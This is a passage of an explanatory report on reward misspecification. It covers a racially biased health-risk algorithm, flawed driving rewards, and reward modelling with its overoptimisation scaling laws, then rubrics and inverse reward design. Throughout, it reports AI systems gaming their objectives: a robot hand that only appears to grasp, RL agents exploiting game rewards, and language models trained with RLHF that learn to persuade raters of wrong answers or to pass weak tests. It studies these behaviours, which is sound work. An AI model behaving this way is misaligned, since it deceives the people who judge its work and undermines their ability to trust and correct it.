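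Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools intended to identify patients with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people generally need more treatment, which raises the cost of their care. But Black patients have less access to care, and the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. A tool that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

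Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software this closely. The tool was well calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but it was not well calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients.

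Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, with 1.90 active conditions on average against 1.20, but their scores were not high enough to reflect that. Comparing only average costs and scores would have missed the problem and might have suggested that the tool favoured Black patients, who cost more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

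The researchers trained three new predictors to find out how much depended on the label, the quantity the software learns to predict. One learned total costs, one learned avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and one learned the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each predictor rated highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
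|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost predictor was best at finding costs and the health predictor at finding illness, so each would have looked successful by the measure used to train it. More data or a larger model would have made the cost predictor better at predicting cost without making it a measure of health.

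The hospital referred patients whom the software scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors could see individual records, but they did little to offset the error in the scores.

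After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model and its inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. It was a first test on existing data, and the company had not yet deployed an improved version when the study appeared in October 2019, about six years after the earliest scores in the study.

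The repair was straightforward because medical records already contained a better measure of health. That measure may still carry over part of the error, since doctors record chronic conditions only in people they see, and patients with poor access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses. The true gap could then be larger than the audit found, and a label based on diagnoses would miss some of it. The intended objective is also open to some dispute. A hospital that mainly wanted to reduce spending could defend cost as the right label, but this tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

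### Published rewards for automated driving

Some faulty rewards can be found with arithmetic, without the tens of thousands of medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues needed to find a faulty label. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they often wrote to the authors for the missing details. The papers covered research projects, not commercial cars.

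The intended objective in driving is to reach a destination safely, legally and comfortably, without unreasonably burdening anyone affected. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the reward was typically a weighted sum of a few terms, such as progress, speed and collisions. Knox and colleagues proposed eight "sanity checks" that anyone can apply to such a formula without training a driving system.

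One check takes two drives, one of which people would agree is better, and calculates which has the higher total reward. Almost everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten reward functions gave enough information to compare the two, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total. In a hypothetical example, a car receives 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision. On a 1,000-metre trip, crashing halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked scores 0.

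A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too much risk. If the penalty in the example rises to 2,000 points, the crash scores −1,500, staying parked scores 0 and a completed trip scores 1,000, which is the right order. Now let *p* be the probability of completing the trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good under this reward when

1,000*p* − 1,500(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 0.6. The reward therefore favours setting out even if the car will crash on 39 percent of its trips. At the point of indifference, the car completes one and a half trips for every half-trip that ends in a crash, or one collision every 2 kilometres.

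Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the published rewards and compared it with collision rates for American drivers. All nine rewards allowed a higher collision rate than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest allowed a rate 2,000 times as high. The teenager's rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion for any of the rewards. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, and the researchers note that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

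A designer might have a good reason to set a small penalty for crashes. If the penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but suggest starting with a more competent policy, or raising the penalty from a small value to its proper one as the agent improves. The final reward would then reflect the risk that people accept.

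The researchers also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. For example, designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The team that built the racing agent reported that its cars did not take the best line through the course, partly because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

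Nobody had reported a car that drove in circles forever. Knox and colleagues suggest this is because designers work by trial and error and would have changed the reward if they saw such behaviour. If so, tuning removes the reward errors that current agents reveal and leaves those that only a better agent would exploit. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, for example, only the larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the ramp.

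The review provides evidence about the rewards but not about how the trained cars drove. Even if a reward scores a crash higher than staying parked, a skilled agent might drive well on ordinary days as long as completing the trip scores highest. The fault would matter when the road is icy and the right decision could be to stay parked.

The nine rewards came from papers dated 2017 to 2020, and their flaws became public in 2021, after the papers had passed peer review. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also noted that some of the eight checks are hard to do by hand. A person can easily compare two chosen drives, for example, but cannot go through every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages undesirable behavior.

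### What collections of anecdotes can prove

Knox and colleagues began with a defined set of papers, so "seven out of nine" is a true proportion, though of a small sample. Much of the best-known evidence about misspecification was not drawn from a defined set. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen were newly documented, with first-hand accounts from the scientists involved.

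Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests that researchers staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone. They wanted surprises from projects with other aims, which makes the reports better evidence that such errors arise without anyone trying to provoke them. Some surprises were welcome, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 and a new method in quantum optics.

One unwelcome behavior had the same structure as the CoastRunners case. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy units have shields that grow back. The agents let these shields recover and then shot at them again instead of destroying the units.

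Several other stories record both the measure that looked good and the observation that contradicted it:

| System | Apparent success | What was happening | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for StarCraft II, in an earlier experiment | Rewards rose as planned | The agents ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI fought for them | Researchers watched the battles |
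| An agent for NetHack, a dungeon game | It found a character called the Oracle in 40 percent of attempts | It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle | Researchers analysed its recorded games |
| An electronic circuit evolved to produce a steady signal | A near-perfect score | It picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers | Researchers connected an oscilloscope |
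| A network that turned aerial photographs into maps and back | It rebuilt the photographs accurately | It had hidden details of each photograph in the map as a faint pattern | Details returned that nobody could see in the map |

The NetHack case also shows that a proxy can be used for years without weaker agents exploiting its flaw, and still be exploited by a stronger one. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding the hallucination trick. The researchers suspected that theirs found it because it explored more effectively, helped by a language model's judgement of what counts as progress.

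These cases involve reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and the training of image generators. A single confirmed case proves that an error can happen, but the cases cannot establish how often it does. Sixty examples could come from a hundred faulty rewards or from a hundred thousand, and nobody keeps a comparable list of rewards that worked. Dharna and colleagues hope to demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 selected stories cannot support a claim about frequency. Measuring frequency would require running systems many times on a fixed set of tasks and counting the failures.

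The selection also affects which errors people hear about, because an error enters a collection only if someone notices it and thinks it worth telling. A boat on fire in a lagoon is much more likely to meet both conditions than a small bias in a risk score. The same caution applies to trends. Rogero places the goblins in a progression from simple exploits to more complex ones, but the order in which people report cases depends partly on what they have learned to look for.

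The collections are more informative about how problems are detected. The researchers in the table all discovered the problem by watching the system, going through its records or taking a separate measurement, not from the score they were optimising. The larger cases were also detected in these ways. Users and employees noticed the goblins, users confirmed what the GPT-4o testers had sensed, and outside researchers found the faults in the health tool and the driving rewards. Reward data helped OpenAI locate the cause of the goblins, but only after somebody had thought to compare the scores of answers with and without them.

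Errors seem to last longer when one person can see less of them. The GPT-4o update's sycophancy was visible within a single conversation, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A single mention of a goblin looked harmless, and the pattern took months to trace. A patient whom the health tool passed over could not know that a healthier person had received the same score. Finding that error required access to the records of nearly 50,000 people and a decision to compare their health instead of their costs.

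## Reward modelling as a remedy

People found most of the errors described in the previous section after training, by looking at what the system did. Reward modelling makes that inspection part of training. The designers ask people to compare examples of the system's behaviour instead of writing a formula for success. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which example people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the specified objective.

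Reward modelling relies on people's ability to recognise a good result that they could not define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula that produced a flip. The robot learned a more elegant flip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

### From judgements to a reward

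Suppose that a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these into the probability that the rater prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, it is one half. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

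If the rewards are 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater picks the first answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all comparisons, so a surprising choice changes them more than an expected one. The trained reward model can then score answers that nobody has judged. This makes the method affordable, but most of the rewards it supplies in training are extrapolations.

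Under the formula, if 90 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 60 percent prefer it, the difference is about 0.4. The difference reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. A tidy layout that nearly everyone likes can therefore earn more reward than the correction of a dangerous mistake that many raters overlook, which makes the objective misweighted even though no designer chose the weights.

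The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which already writes fluently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − *c* × KL,

where KL is the divergence between the trained and the starting policy and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy reweights the answers as in the worked example with three behaviours, with 1/*c* in place of *β*. If the two answers above start out equally likely and *c* is 0.5, the trained model gives the first one 88 percent of the time. If *c* is 0.1, it almost never gives the second.

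### The hand that seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were the first to make reward modelling work with large neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the true reward. Raters compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. With 700 judgements, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 judgements per game, some Atari agents matched or beat agents trained on the true reward, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

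On one task, human judgements worked better than artificial ones generated exactly from the true reward. Raters had been told to prefer behaviour in which the four-legged robot stood upright, and this gave the robot useful guidance towards its goal.

The method also produced a new kind of failure. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The video looked like a successful grasp even to careful raters, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

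A different failure appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) shows a clearer case from Atari. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game fell sharply.

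Raters could have corrected the Pong agent, because anyone who watched a long rally would have seen the problem. The grasping hand was harder for them to correct, because watching it misled them.

### Judging what people cannot judge alone

Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general research programme. They assumed that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with every kind of specification problem at once. A suitable reward function exists, since one could reward all the acceptable courses of behaviour and no others, but it is hard to learn such a function from a practical number of judgements. They described exploitation of the reward model's errors as possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

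The second assumption, that judging a result is easier than producing it, has support from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip is quick and gives a definite answer. Human evaluation is less reliable, because a well-written report can persuade a reader to accept a false conclusion.

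Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling for results that people cannot judge alone, such as machine code or the design of a company's network. Developers first train an assistant on a simple task that people can judge. The assistant then helps people judge the results of a harder task, and developers use those judgements to train a more capable system. That system can help people judge the next task.

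"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can check a summary against a few chapters, and can use the summaries to judge the novels.

This division of labour has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot contradicts itself, the novelist has no incentive to avoid contradictions. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for what that division leaves out. They leave open whether small errors would grow from one level to the next. An assistant that slightly favours exciting summaries would make novels look better than they are, and the novelist trained on those judgements might later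 become an assistant itself. Another assistant could be trained to look for this bias, so errors need not grow, but the programme depends on such checks working.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model increasingly hard against a learned reward. Because asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models while recording the gold score.

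They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were close to

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

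Each method has its own fitted values of *α* and *β*, and *β* here is not the optimisation pressure of the earlier example. Roughly, *α* describes how fast optimisation helps at first, and *β* how fast the benefit turns into harm. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and choosing among more would make the selected answers worse on average.

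Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data with *n* up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. The prediction held, so the formula can extrapolate beyond the data used to fit it.

Larger reward models had smaller values of *β*, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Making the policy larger had little effect on overoptimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. This differs from Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, in which larger networks exploited the reward more, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

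The widely used KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. In effect, strengthening the penalty was like stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

If stopping in time is what matters, designers need to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons, *M*. In their model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

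√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Allowing much less than ln *M* wastes information, and allowing much more risks overoptimisation. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. If it held far beyond the tested range, doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

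The problem persists in newer methods that do without a separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge the answers, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods.

All these experiments use the gold model or GPT-4 as the ground truth, so they measure only how far the learned objective departs from the judgements it was trained on. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between those judgements and what people actually want, and mention the grasping hand as an example.

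### Why a low error is not enough

A designer might test the reward model on new comparisons and use it only if its error is low. Fluri and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the average error is low enough, the policy trained on the reward model will have low regret, meaning it will lose little true reward. But how low the error must be depends on the data, and for any level a designer chooses, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can pass the test and still produce a policy with high regret.

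The three-behaviour example shows how both statements can be true. Behaviours A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −5, and C makes up 1 percent of the data. Optimisation will settle on C only if the reward model scores C above B. The smallest average error that allows this is just over 0.06, which comes from overrating C by just over 6 on 1 percent of the data. An average error below 0.06 therefore guarantees that optimisation settles on B. If C made up only one case in 10,000, the same guarantee would require an average error below 0.0006.

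The test counts each error in proportion to how common the behaviour is in the data, but training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. An error on a rare behaviour therefore hardly affects the test result but can determine what the system ends up doing.

Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist with a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The example again suggests why. A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of ln(1/*p*) from the starting policy, where *p* is C's starting probability. The divergence is 4.6 if *p* is one in 100 and 9.2 if *p* is one in 10,000. So making C a hundred times rarer reduces its effect on the average error a hundredfold but only doubles the penalty. The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would rise about a hundredfold, which is one reason to prefer it.

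Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can work well if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they expect that later sources of reward could have heavier tails.

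### Approval without correctness

In the theorem, low error means closeness to the true reward, but designers can only measure closeness to what raters said. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where correctness can be measured separately from raters' approval.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared judgements of the model's outputs from before and after its training, using 250 questions per task,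 without telling the raters which model had produced an output.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of that task and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who usually wrote two or three simple tests each. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

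| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reading model became better at inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer and at keeping its argument consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they do not seem to have put in less effort. Models trained on correctness itself became more accurate and misled people far less often.

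*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination from ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary practice. It reports that the original code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, which were not given the story at all, could only reward answers that sounded right.

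The ICLR Blogposts team gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer language model but still the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. The team tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human raters. It also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that experiment.

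Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about well-run training but better evidence about training in which the judge cannot check the facts. That condition is fairly common outside the laboratory. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a legal opinion usually cannot verify it independently. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using different tests. After feedback training, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a test set called Marketplace, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading selections of true facts all became more common at the same time.

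Raters may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or had formed on the spot from details of the question. They examined two collections of ratings used for RLHF. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A reward model trained on all the ratings would learn from these answers as if they expressed stable preferences.

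### Rubrics, tests and uncertainty

Developers have since tried to make the objective more explicit. In one increasingly common method, a person or a language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Another language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Unlike a reward model's single number, these scores show which criteria an answer met.

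A rubric can still omit something important. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for naming the likely cause, 2 for warning about a drug interaction and 1 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that does all three but cites two invented studies scores 6, while an accurate answer that omits when to see a doctor scores 5. Training will favour invented studies if they tend to appear in the longer answers that meet every criterion.

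*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from mistakes by the judge. In its experiments, the judge used in training sometimes marked criteria as met when stronger judges said they were not. Using a stronger judge reduced these mistakes, but the trained model could still score higher than the original model on the rubric and lose to it when equally strong judges compared their answers without a rubric. The trained model met the listed criteria but got worse on qualities the rubric did not mention, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

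*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the policy does not keep optimising the same rubric. It measures the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and fix a rubric's defects before training starts. Omitting criteria may stop a model from relying on one badly worded criterion, but it cannot add a missing one. Fixing the rubric first can, provided the search for defects identifies what is missing.

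Where an answer can be checked mechanically, developers often reward a model for passing tests or reaching the right final answer instead of relying on judgement, so a confident tone cannot sway a rater. But this brings back a hand-written objective, with the risks described in the sections on experiments. Wang and colleagues add that when only the final answer is rewarded, a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation.

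Another approach is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several models to estimate the value of each action, collects several ratings of the action, and reduces the weight of the reward when the models or the raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small simulated tasks with artificial raters. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where models or raters disagree most. That is plausible for unfamiliar behaviour, but several people watching the robot hand from the same camera would all have wrongly agreed that it was grasping the object.

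### Written principles

Developers can also write general principles that apply to every prompt and have a language model judge answers by them. These judgements then train the policy in much the same way as human ones. Shan and Shao describe such a set of principles, often called a constitution, as a source of rubrics for particular prompts. This method lets a few people set an objective for millions of answers, but Wang and colleagues note that the policy also inherits the judging model's blind spots.

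Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) addresses the weakness of lists. The document, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, replaced an earlier list of separate principles. It keeps some absolute prohibitions but generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", and it tries to give reasons for the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself, and to find the best action in situations Anthropic did not foresee. It compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement rather than follow a checklist.

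In this report's terms, a rule is a proxy and the reason for it describes part of the intended objective, so giving a model the reason can help with cases the rules omit. Suppose a rule requires a model to recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom. A model given only this rule will recommend a doctor even to a doctor who is discussing a patient. If the model is also given the reason, which is to get people the care they need, it can identify the advice as pointless in that case.

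Reasons help only if training makes the model act on them. Training still has to score particular answers, and if it gives higher scores to answers that sound thoughtful, the model may learn to sound thoughtful. A model can also explain a principle well and act against it, as the evidence on reward hacking showed. If the reasons are mistaken, a model that follows them faithfully will repeat the mistake in situations where no rule would have applied.

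### Which errors fresh judgement corrects

Reward modelling works best on errors that are obvious to anyone who looks. A rater comparing a boat on the course with a burning boat in a lagoon would easily prefer the first, and OpenAI would not have needed to foresee the boat's behaviour in the lagoon. People can also weigh considerations against each other without assigning a number to each.

Reward modelling deals less well with errors of scope, because designers still decide how much raters see. For example, two-second clips do not show whether a boat finishes its race. ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's sycophancy were probably at least partly errors of scope. Designers no longer write the reward, but they choose the clip length, the instructions and the raters, and a mistake in any of these becomes part of the objective.

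Repeating the judgements during training helps much more with errors about behaviours that are rare at first and become common later. In the three-behaviour example, raters see 200 outputs in the first 100 comparisons, and only about two of them are C. If training then raises C to 58 percent of behaviour, the next 100 comparisons will include about 116 examples of it. The reward model therefore gets the most evidence about whatever the policy has started to do, which a frozen reward model would lack.

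Gao and colleagues used their curves to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If *k* rounds divide the same total distance *d*, the final gold score rises by *βd* ln *k*. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same across rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds directly, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

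More rounds of feedback do not help when the raters are misled. With the grasping hand, another thousand comparisons of the same video would have trained the reward model to reward the illusion more reliably. The white lines helped because they let raters see depth, and the reading model improved once the reward model and the policy both had access to the story.

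## Value learning as a remedy

A reward model learns from people's judgements, but the policy still treats its scores as final, even when the model rates what only looks like a grasp as a real one. In value learning, the system treats the intended objective as unknown. It uses everything people say or do, including any reward function they write, as evidence about that objective, and chooses actions by considering all the objectives consistent with the evidence.

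A boat-racing system of this kind would treat the game's score as evidence about the intended goal. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to "finish fast" and 0.3 to "collect points", which would give it a reason to ask a person before spending the whole race collecting points in a lagoon.

### Learning what to value

Proposals for "value learners" go back at least to 2011. These agents have to learn the utility function they maximise, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number. In 2015 Soares examined how one might work. He noted that nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, yet a system can learn to do it from labelled examples. A value learner could similarly learn from outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad.

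The labeled examples will leave some cases undecided. If they contain only happy people and suffering people, they do not determine how to rate a smiling doll. Soares wants the system to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it would also have to know which gaps matter. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and does not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

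A system that understood people well could work out that they care more about brains than breezes. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, in which the system marks part of its model of the world as the operator, extracts the operator's preferences from that part, and rates outcomes by them. The ratings then depend on the system's understanding of people, which alone would not make it act on their wishes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed mathematical models of such systems.

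### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the idea to reward functions. Their imaginary engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that works well on those. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava, and if it optimizes Alice's reward as written, it may drive through the lava.

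Alice's reward is good evidence about what she wants on grass and dirt, but it is no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

Here *V* is the average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and *β* measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At *β* = 0 the designer might write anything, and as *β* grows the designer becomes more likely to choose one of the best proxies. Bayes' rule then reverses the inference:

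P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward).

The last factor is the prior, the probability the robot gave each possible true reward before it saw the proxy. To calculate the first factor exactly, the robot has to compare Alice's proxy with every other proxy she could have written and work out what behaviour each would have produced. This takes too much computation in all but tiny problems, so the researchers used approximations. One treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then reasons as if she had shown it that behaviour *β* times.

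No behaviour in the training environment touches lava. *V* is therefore the same whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful, and the robot's probabilities for these cases do not change. The robot remains uncertain about lava even if Alice's formula happens to give lava a number.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive through it. Suppose a direct route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten cells of dirt. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, −1 and 8 for a lava cell. The average lava reward is −1, so the direct route has an expected reward of −6 and the detour −10. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes the direct route. A cautious planner takes the detour because its worst case is −10, compared with −24 for the direct route.

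Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of worst-case planning in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously were less likely to enter any lava than robots that took the proxy literally.

A second test simulated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, so a reward based on either one would have produced the same behaviour. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The cautious robot headed for the cells that registered as the target on both sensors.

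The researchers then replaced the labels with 50 numbers describing each cell, none of which indicated lava. The robot still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward came from a formula fitted directly to these numbers. When the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

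Caution can also make the robot miss rewards. If lava had really been worth 8, the direct route would have earned 12, and the robot would not have taken it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. They expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

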